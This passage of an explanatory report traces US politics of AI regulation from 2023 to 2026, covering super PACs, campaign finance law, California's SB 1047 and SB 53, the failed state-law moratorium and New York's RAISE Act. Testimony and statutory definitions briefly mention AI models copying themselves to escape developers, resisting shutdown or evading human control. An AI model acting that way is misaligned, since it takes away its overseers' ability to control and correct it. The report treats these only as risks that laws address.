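# How super PACs and members of Congress changed their positions on AI regulation and catastrophic risk, 2023 to 2026

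## What super PACs may do and what the argument over AI law is about

Since 2023, the debate over regulating artificial intelligence in the United States has expanded from Senate hearings to state laws, federal bills and election spending. Politicians disagree about whether the federal government or the states should write the rules, and about which dangers the rules should address, from higher power bills to a loss of human control over AI systems. Two rival networks of political committees have joined the debate. OpenAI's president and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped finance one, Leading the Future, while the other, Public First, backs candidates who favor safety rules. Both work mainly through super PACs, a type of political committee with its own legal rules.

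### Super PACs, campaigns and nonprofits

For the 2026 elections, one person could give a federal candidate's campaign up to $3,500 per election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025). A company may not give a candidate any money from its treasury. A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them.

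Two 2010 court decisions created this arrangement. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court allowed companies and unions to spend their own funds on election advertising, as long as they did so independently of candidates. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not cap contributions to groups that only spend independently. The court reasoned that such spending carries no risk of corruption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024). The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists the forbidden donors as foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations.

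Super PACs pay for independent expenditures, which are communications that expressly urge voters to elect or defeat a federal candidate and are made without coordination with any candidate or party. If a super PAC coordinates an advertisement with a candidate, the law treats the cost as a contribution, which a super PAC may not make. The Campaign Legal Center (2023), which campaigns for stricter rules, wrote that the laws against coordination "routinely go unenforced." Since then enforcement has stopped almost entirely. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which is responsible for enforcing these laws, had only two members left in October 2026, as reported in CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). By December, vacancies had kept it from meeting on possible violations for 19 months, according to a New York Times report excerpted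 in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). Leading the Future launched in August 2025, so the AI super PACs have never operated under a commission able to act against them.

On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that political parties may spend without limit in coordination with their own candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). Super PACs still may not do this.

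The networks also include political nonprofits, usually called 501(c)(4)s after their section of the tax code. Their official purpose is to promote social welfare, but the IRS lets them do some campaign work as long as it is not their primary activity. They appeal to donors because they generally don't have to disclose publicly who funds them.

| | Most one person may give | Company money | Gifts to candidates | Names of donors |
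|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election | No | Receives them | Public above $200 |
| Super PAC | No limit | Yes | No | Public above $200 |
| Political nonprofit | No limit | Yes | No | Usually secret |

Super PACs must periodically report their donors and payments to the FEC. Under the rules in the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, they must also report independent expenditures within 48 hours once these reach $10,000 in a race. In the last weeks before an election, they must report within 24 hours once the spending reaches $1,000. These filings are public, so anyone can see within days which candidate a super PAC has paid to help or hurt.

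Donors can stay anonymous by giving to a nonprofit that then gives to a super PAC, because the super PAC's filing names only the nonprofit. In *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026), Issue One counted $197.7 million that reached the two parties' four main congressional super PACs this way between January 2025 and June 2026. A nonprofit can also advertise directly. NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet, explained that such a group may praise or attack a named candidate's record on AI and, if it avoids phrases like "vote for" or "defeat," has to submit only an annual tax filing with no public list of donors. Television and radio advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election are an exception and do require a report. But Vandewalker (2026), in *A Better Balance for Campaign Finance Disclosure*, points out that Congress wrote that rule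 in 2002 and left the internet out of it, and that payments to influencers largely escape disclosure too. No filing records the policy a donor hopes to get for the money.

### Pledged, raised and spent

News reports about super PACs often quote one large number without saying what it measures. For the crypto industry's super PACs in early 2026, the possible numbers varied widely. White (2026) found in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* that a new committee, the Fellowship PAC, said it had secured $100 million, while the industry's super PACs held $221 million in cash and had spent $3 million, mainly on special elections in Florida and Virginia that were already over. The Fellowship PAC's first filing disclosed no receipts and no cash. White's headline total of $288 million in industry "spending" consisted mostly of donations to committees, which had not yet spent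 nearly all of that money.

Figures for the AI networks need the same care. Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. NOTUS reported that the lead super PAC's own filing for the year showed $50.3 million. The larger figure covers several groups, including a nonprofit that does not file such reports. Subtracting one figure from the other would not show what the network spent, because the groups also transfer money among themselves.

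Pledged money can't reach voters until it is spent, but the pledge can influence a candidate who hears about it. The crypto industry based its 2024 campaign on this effect.

### Fairshake's strategy in 2024

Fairshake was the crypto industry's main super PAC. It and two affiliates spent about $135 million on more than 50 candidates in the 2024 elections, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto’s $135 Million Campaign Is Undefeated in 48 Races So Far* (2024). Fairshake's largest backers were Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple.

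Fairshake supported allies in both parties. It spent $10 million each on Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, Democrats running for the Senate who had voted for the industry's bills in the House. It spent more against opponents, including over $40 million in Ohio to replace Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* (2025) repeats a New Yorker quotation from a person familiar with the approach, who said Fairshake would help politicians who supported crypto and that its message to the others was "we will tear you apart."

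The advertisements barely mentioned crypto. In Ohio they promised lower gas prices, an end to illegal immigration and protection for Social Security. Polls showed that most Americans did not care about the industry, so mentioning it would have gained little. A former Coinbase employee said the aim was to hit politicians "where they are most sensitive—reelection" (Axios, *Silicon Valley's political muscles*, 2024).

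All 48 of the group's candidates whose races had a result by the Friday after the election had won, but that record overstates how well the strategy worked. The group spent $3 million on a Republican in deep-red West Virginia and $1 million on a Michigan Democrat who took more than 68% of the vote. The record also leaves out the primaries, where Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024) counted 36 successes in 42 attempts. Ohio was an important win, but Brown was a Democrat defending a seat in a state that Donald Trump had carried, and nobody can say how much the advertising contributed to his narrow defeat.

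The threat of spending may have mattered more than the spending itself. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes corporate money in elections, reports that the crypto industry pledged to enter Montana's Senate race without saying which side it would support. Jon Tester, the Democratic incumbent, who had been a crypto skeptic, then voted for pro-crypto legislation, and by late August Fairshake had announced no further plans in the state. This sequence is consistent with the threat having influenced Tester but doesn't prove it, since he was also running in a state Trump had won and had other reasons to look moderate.

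Backing both parties also angered partisans in each. Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, broke with Fairshake over Ohio, though he later gave to Leading the Future. The Winklevoss twins, who own the crypto exchange Gemini, moved more than $21 million to a new pro-Trump committee. Winning elections also did not quickly produce the law the industry most wanted. White noted in early 2026 that the crypto market bill was still stuck in the Senate.

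AI donors copied the model anyway. Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, co-founded Leading the Future, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) described the new group's donors as drawing on crypto's success. That success depended partly on voters having no strong views on crypto, a condition that was missing for AI. Brad Carson, a former congressman who co-founded Public First, told NOTUS that AI is a technology "that everyone has a view on." The difference is real, although Carson leads the rival side and had every reason to point it out.

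### Preemption and the two meanings of a national standard

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. This is called preemption, and Congress can choose how far it goes. It can set a minimum standard and let states be stricter, set a single national rule and forbid states to add to it, or bar states from regulating and set no federal rules in their place.

Older federal laws have created national standards, in the sense that one policy applies everywhere, with very different results. For the riskiest medical devices, federal law requires government approval before sale and bars states from imposing their own requirements. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 also barred states from regulating fares and routes, but it ended federal control of them too, so airlines could set both themselves.

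Voters can therefore learn almost nothing from the phrase "national framework" about how strict a politician wants AI law to be. Leading the Future said it would support candidates of either party who favor a "national regulatory framework for AI," a phrase NOTUS called an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. The industry says that companies cannot sensibly follow dozens of different rulebooks and that delay helps China. Its critics answer that Congress rarely passes technology laws, so stopping the states first would probably leave no rules at all. The clearest example of what they fear is a moratorium, a ban of several years on states enforcing their AI laws. The useful questions about any proposal are which state laws it would cancel, what federal duties would replace them, and whether those duties would begin before or after the cancellation.

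### Catastrophic risk and the issues that move voters

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, very large damage or a loss of human control. The usual examples are a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, a cyberattack that disables power grids, and an AI system that works against its operators, who cannot shut it down. Laws meant to prevent these outcomes mostly cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These laws may require companies to test a model before release, publish safety plans or report serious incidents. The strictest version is licensing, which bars a company from releasing a model until the government approves it.

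Most voters have other complaints about AI. Data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, use a lot of electricity, and their neighbors blame them for higher bills. Workers fear for their jobs, and parents worry about what chatbots say to children. These problems call for different laws, covering utility rates, land use, employment, age limits and product liability. A senator can support both more data centers and strict testing of frontier models, or oppose both.

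Campaigns mix these issues together. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) quotes Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, who attributed the backlash to the data center buildout and to AI companies whose systems "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all." Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws and then ran for Congress, complained to NOTUS about the industry's power over work, schools, utility bills and the climate. None of his complaints was about catastrophic risk, although the law that made him a target is about safety. So a politician who turns against data centers has not necessarily changed position on catastrophic risk. But some people who fear a catastrophe also support limits on building data centers, because having fewer of them would slow the training of new models.

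### What counts as a change of position

Statements, sponsored legislation, votes and spending are the four kinds of evidence that a politician or a committee has changed position.

Statements are the easiest step for a politician to take. In 2024 Sam Brown, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Nevada, added a line about crypto to his list of campaign priorities after Fairshake and its affiliates had spent more than $14 million on advertising in other races. Mike Rogers, a Republican who had said in 2017 that he was "not a big fan of Bitcoin," had changed his position by the time he ran for the Senate in Michigan in 2024. The Fairshake network still spent over $10 million supporting his opponent, Slotkin, who had a voting record on the issue. Some statements are politically risky, especially those that contradict the speaker's own party, president or donors.

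Sponsoring a bill commits a member to a text that opponents can quote, but few sponsors have to answer for a law's effects, because most bills never pass. Members have introduced dozens or hundreds of campaign finance bills in every Congress since the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service, but major changes to campaign finance law have been rare.

A recorded vote is politically riskier than a speech because it is permanent and may decide the outcome. In May 2024, 71 House Democrats defied the Biden administration to vote for a crypto bill, which is stronger evidence of their position than friendly speeches. But members can vote only on what their leaders bring to the floor, and large packages mix many subjects, so a vote for a defense bill that contains one AI clause may have nothing to do with AI.

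Spending is the main evidence of what super PACs and their donors want. The amount has to be judged against the size of the fund, since $1 million is a small commitment for a group with $200 million. Motives are also hard to infer, because a committee may back a candidate who is certain to win simply to have a friend in office, and its advertisements may not mention the issue it cares about. A super PAC that stops attacking candidates who favor regulation has changed its policy, and not just its spending, only if it also asks Congress for a different law.

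Even if many members sincerely change their minds, Congress may not pass a law. Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing and a vote, and party leaders control what reaches the floor of each chamber. In the Senate, most bills then need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, though certain budget bills, which must deal with taxes and spending, need only a majority. Both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president can veto it. Leaders sometimes get around these obstacles by attaching a proposal to a bill that Congress feels obliged to pass, such as the annual defense bill.

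The secrecy of political nonprofits has survived because of the Senate's 60-vote rule. In June 2010 the House voted 219 to 206 to pass the DISCLOSE Act, which aimed to make more of the money behind election advertising public. Senate votes to end debate on the companion bill failed 57 to 41 in July and 59 to 39 in September, when it was one vote short. The versions introduced in the 2023–2024 Congress got no further than referral to a committee, where persuading the chair would have helped more than speeches by many other members.

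## From the first Senate hearings to the fight over state laws, 2023 to 2025

### The first hearing and the closed forums

In 2023 few senators argued openly against regulating AI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the best-known AI company, asked them to regulate it. On May 16, six months after the release of ChatGPT, he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He suggested that the government combine licensing with testing for models above a certain level of capability, according to the official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

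John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, pressed each witness for specific rules. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale and could revoke the license. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency and that he had in mind the far more powerful systems he expected later.

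The late Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, was the senator most enthusiastic about the idea. He pointed out that nobody may build a nuclear power plant without a license and said Congress should create an agency that could put an AI company out of business by withdrawing its license. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham and three Democrats, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, as supporters of a federal AI agency. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, opposed a new agency. She wanted strict rules for risky uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than "regulating the technology itself." Opponents of frontier model laws have used versions of that argument ever since.

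Catastrophic risk came up at the hearing, but the senators spent little time on it. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and that Congress might damage the technology by regulating what it did not understand. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, then asked about elections and personal data. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, quoted an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and another witness, pointed out that Altman had not yet named his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world," but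 did not describe how.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about songwriters whose work companies had used to train AI models. She also complained that Congress had never passed a national privacy law that would override state laws.

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI (Miller, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, 2023) and organized a series of closed meetings instead. More than 60 senators came to the first, on September 13, to hear Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and others. When Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand (Axios, *CEOs tell senators*, 2023). Musk wanted a new federal department for AI and told reporters afterwards that the technology was "potentially harmful to all humans everywhere" (Axios, *Musk, other tech giants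 agree legislation needed to regulate AI*, 2023).

The participants who raised their hands for some government role did not commit to a particular law. They disagreed on how to regulate AI and which agency should do it, The Hill reported. Existential risk was one of many topics at the forums, along with copyright, privacy, elections and the workforce, according to VentureBeat. In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators published the result, a "roadmap" that called for at least $32 billion a year in research funding and left the committees to write the rules. Neither chamber voted on a licensing bill in 2023 or 2024. Support for strong regulation in 2023 therefore consisted almost entirely of statements, and it's unclear how many of the senators who praised the idea would have voted for it.

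### California's SB 1047

The first serious legislative test of whether Democrats would regulate catastrophic risk came in California. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, known as SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). It targeted what its text called "critical harms," including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). To qualify, a harm had to involve mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

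The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model, give the plan to the state attorney general, and keep the ability to switch off any model under their control. The attorney general could have sued if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, protected whistleblowers and barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers could have released a model without a license or other state approval, but they would have risked a lawsuit if their precautions turned out to be poor.

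Wiener weakened the bill in August in response to the industry. Bustamante writes that Wiener dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty for perjury. The amended bill still included a smaller supervisory board. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16. The Senate, which had approved an earlier version 32 to 1, passed the amended bill 30 to 9.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued in a letter to Wiener that rules on the security risks of frontier models should come from the federal government. This was formally consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he had asked for a federal agency. But SB 1047 would have required less of OpenAI than the licensing system Altman had described, and no federal bill that the company could support instead was close to passing. Anthropic had asked for changes and got many of them. Its chief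 executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Amodei was not certain. Musk supported the bill.

AI researchers were divided too. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the field's most prominent figures, urged California to adopt SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, spoke against it. Much of the opposition concerned open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. The president of Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, told Roll Call (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024) that a developer who had done the right safety tests might still be liable for what somebody else did with a modified copy. NetChoice's coalition letter, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), complained that the bill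 "regulates model development instead of misuse." IBM had made the same point the year before.

The opposition from Congress was more surprising, because its members rarely ask a governor to veto a state bill. Eight House Democrats from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Newsom on August 15. They objected that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored harms that AI was already causing, such as disinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in an open letter quoted by KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster.

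Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) set out the fullest version of the case in a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly. They argued that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem, and that standards and tests for dangerous capabilities were so immature that the state would be ordering companies to meet requirements nobody knew how to write. They also said there was too little evidence to justify such a restrictive law. To address the risk of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. They argued that a California law could not stop someone in another state from publishing a model that Californians could then download. They also worried that the law would discourage open-source releases and entrench the largest companies.

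Their last argument was that states should defer to Congress on this subject, although the two had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption. After the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance," according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

These objections were substantive, and the one about immature testing was hard to dismiss in 2024. The argument for federal action was weaker, because Congress had no comparable bill near passage. Lofgren, Eshoo and fellow signer Ro Khanna represented Silicon Valley, so their objections matched their constituents' economic interests. Pelosi told KQED that her position had nothing to do with speculation that Wiener might run against her daughter for Pelosi's House seat.

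In the letter, Lofgren and Eshoo also supported protection for whistleblowers, a public computing cluster for researchers called CalCompute, and a requirement that developers report publicly on their safety measures. After the veto, Brad Carson, who led the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and later co-founded the Public First network, wrote to the members who had asked for it. MacKenzie reports in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that Carson urged them to pass the provisions they had praised. Congress had passed none of those provisions by the end of 2025.

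Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, for reasons that differed from those of the House Democrats. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to defining the regulated models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a risky setting, such as for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He added that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

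Newsom also mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He did not say in his message how much this influenced him compared with the argument about small models. If small models had been his only worry, a broader bill would have solved the problem, and the industry would have fought it harder, but the bill he signed a year later was narrower.

### The moratorium of 2025

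By the spring of 2025, Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers, and the argument in Washington had turned from how to regulate AI to how to stop the states from regulating it. At a hearing on May 8, Altman told Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). He also told the senators that requiring government approval before a company releases a model would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Two years earlier he had proposed such a requirement for the most capable models, which makes this one of the clearest position changes on record, though only in what he said.

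Cruz raised the idea of a moratorium at that hearing, and within days House Republicans put one in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. Under it, no state or local government could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models," AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years (quoted in Hung 2026). It applied to existing laws as well as new ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The exceptions, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) describes as narrow, covered state measures that made it easier to use AI, general laws not specific to AI, and some criminal laws. The provision contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

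The House passed the whole package by 215 votes to 214 on May 22 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). The vote is almost no guide to what members thought of AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the package but said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

Supporters could argue for the ban while still taking the risks seriously. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that AI does not stop at state borders and that the Constitution gives the federal government the power to regulate interstate commerce. But Moreno doubted that the House text would pass the Senate. The package was a budget bill, and the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from such bills if they have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. The Center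 for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, explained that a plain ban on state laws was unlikely to survive that test.

Cruz therefore tied the ban to federal funding in the text he released on June 5. States that regulated AI would lose subsidies from BEAD (Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment), a $42.45 billion federal broadband program. A revision later that month added $500 million for broadband and AI projects and called the moratorium a "temporary pause," as Axios (2025) reported. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the revised version.

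The two sides then disagreed about how much money a state would put at risk by keeping its AI laws. Cruz maintained that only the new $500 million was affected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that a court would most likely read the text as covering all $42.45 billion. They also found that companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its law. If they were right, the optional, conditional grant Cruz described would have worked much like the House's ban.

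Opposition to the moratorium crossed party lines. Republican senators Blackburn, Hawley and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had publicly opposed it. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, organized Republican governors against it. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement by its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, counted among the opponents 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and groups as far apart politically as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress.

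Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn negotiated a compromise under which the moratorium would last five years. States could still enforce laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*.

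The deal collapsed over that condition. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, Cantwell's staff argued that companies would call every attempt to restrain them an undue burden, including the thousands of pending lawsuits over social media and children. They also pointed out that the exemption covered only "generally applicable" laws, while a law about chatbots is specific to AI. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of labor unions, called the compromise "dangerously worse" than the original in a statement collected by the Senate Commerce Committee, because even long-standing common law would have to pass the same test.

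On the evening of June 30, Blackburn withdrew from the deal. She said the language was not acceptable to the people who most needed protection, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. She and Cantwell then proposed an amendment to remove the whole provision, with Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, as cosponsors. Shortly after four in the morning on July 1, the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1. Cruz voted for it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed Trump's broader bill, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

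Cruz said on the Senate floor that the deal "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). He said Trump had called it a terrific agreement. He blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups," among others, and did not mention the Republican governors.

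### What the 99 to 1 vote shows about catastrophic risk

The Senate was less united than the vote suggests. If every Democrat opposed the moratorium, the positions Republicans had announced by June 30 would have produced about 51 votes to remove it: the 47 Democrats and their independent allies, plus Blackburn, Hawley, Johnson and Collins. Without Blackburn there would have been 50, and an amendment fails on a tie, so her change of mind may well have decided the outcome. Once the moratorium was lost, its supporters had little reason to go on record for it with the tax bill still to finish. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, noted that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

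Blackburn's reasons for opposing the moratorium had little to do with catastrophic risk. In her office's statement, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she warned that the moratorium could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives." She did not oppose preemption in principle, but she wanted Congress to first pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law, which would themselves override state laws. She had raised the same concerns about artists and privacy with Altman in 2023. Her one change of position was her agreement with Cruz, which she reversed within days.

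Cantwell's list of threatened state laws and lawsuits has dozens of items. It covers chatbots that encourage suicide, rent-setting algorithms, election deepfakes, discrimination in hiring, and robocalls, which Arkansas had regulated since 1981. Nothing on it concerns AI-assisted weapons or loss of control, partly because no state had a catastrophic risk law in force. Newsom had vetoed California's, and New York's legislature had passed one only in June, which the governor had not yet signed.

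Some opponents of the moratorium were concerned about catastrophic risk. Carson's organization campaigned against it, and Amodei argued in a *New York Times* essay that ten years was far too long to restrict the states when AI was advancing so quickly. But they were a small part of a coalition that also included country musicians, bereaved parents and governors defending their own powers. The vote is good evidence that in mid-2025 the Senate would not cancel state laws without offering federal protection in exchange, but it doesn't show how many senators feared catastrophe. It left the states free to pass laws about catastrophic risk, and California soon did.

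### SB 53

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise the state on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, co-led the group. In June 2025 it recommended that California require companies to publish more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener wrote these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047.

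The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. It places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, or evading the control of its developer or user.

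Each large developer must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing these risks. The plan must explain how the developer protects unreleased models from theft and handles the dangers of using a model inside the company. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessment. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law bars retaliation against employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

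SB 53 leaves out the parts of SB 1047 that companies fought hardest. It does not require developers to hire outside auditors or to be able to shut a model down, and it does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. A weak plan is legal as long as it covers the required subjects and the company follows it. The remaining provisions, including CalCompute, are close to the list that Lofgren and Eshoo said in 2024 they could support. Newsom also kept the large size threshold that he had criticized in his veto message.

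Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had already agreed to follow comparable federal or European rules. Companies that disliked state rules still had reason to seek action from Congress.

### The second attempt and Trump's December order

In November 2025 Republican leaders in the House looked for a way to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. By then the industry had a super PAC, Leading the Future, which had launched in August. Trump also publicly asked Congress for a single federal standard, whereas in the summer senators had heard his view mainly through Cruz's account of a phone call. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) described Trump's involvement as the difference from the first attempt.

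The opposition was much the same. On November 25, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) gives their reasons, which were again harms that voters know: scams, "delusional" chatbot output that damages mental health, and chatbots that talk to children in highly inappropriate ways. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the place for preemption, and the final text left it out. There was no roll-call vote on preemption, so few of the members who opposed it can be identified from its failure.

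Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11 titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence." The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of state laws it considered onerous, and told the department to withhold some of the remaining BEAD money from states that had them. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override the states' own, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when existing federal law already overrode state laws.

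A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 remained in force after December 11. The order's immediate power came from the threat of lawsuits and lost grants. That threat could discourage a governor from signing a new law even if the government never won a case, much as a super PAC's pledge can discourage a candidate.

The order also instructed two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure or the states' own use of AI. The child safety exception addressed the Republican complaint that had done most to defeat the moratorium. The order made no exception for laws on catastrophic risk, which suggests the White House had learned which state laws Republicans would defend and did not expect many of them to object on behalf of SB 53.

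### New York's RAISE Act

Just over a week after the order, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act despite the threat of federal lawsuits. Assemblymember Alex Bores, by then a candidate for Congress, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes had sponsored it. Hochul had insisted on changes, which the legislature agreed to make.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul's changes removed the prohibition, brought the text close to California's law, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

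Large frontier developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it gives officials no power to approve a model before its release.

At the end of 2025, the two strongest state laws on catastrophic risk were disclosure laws. Both were in states run by Democrats, where Democratic governors had removed or vetoed stricter terms. Republican leaders in Washington still wanted to override the laws.

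### Where the main actors stood at the end of 2025

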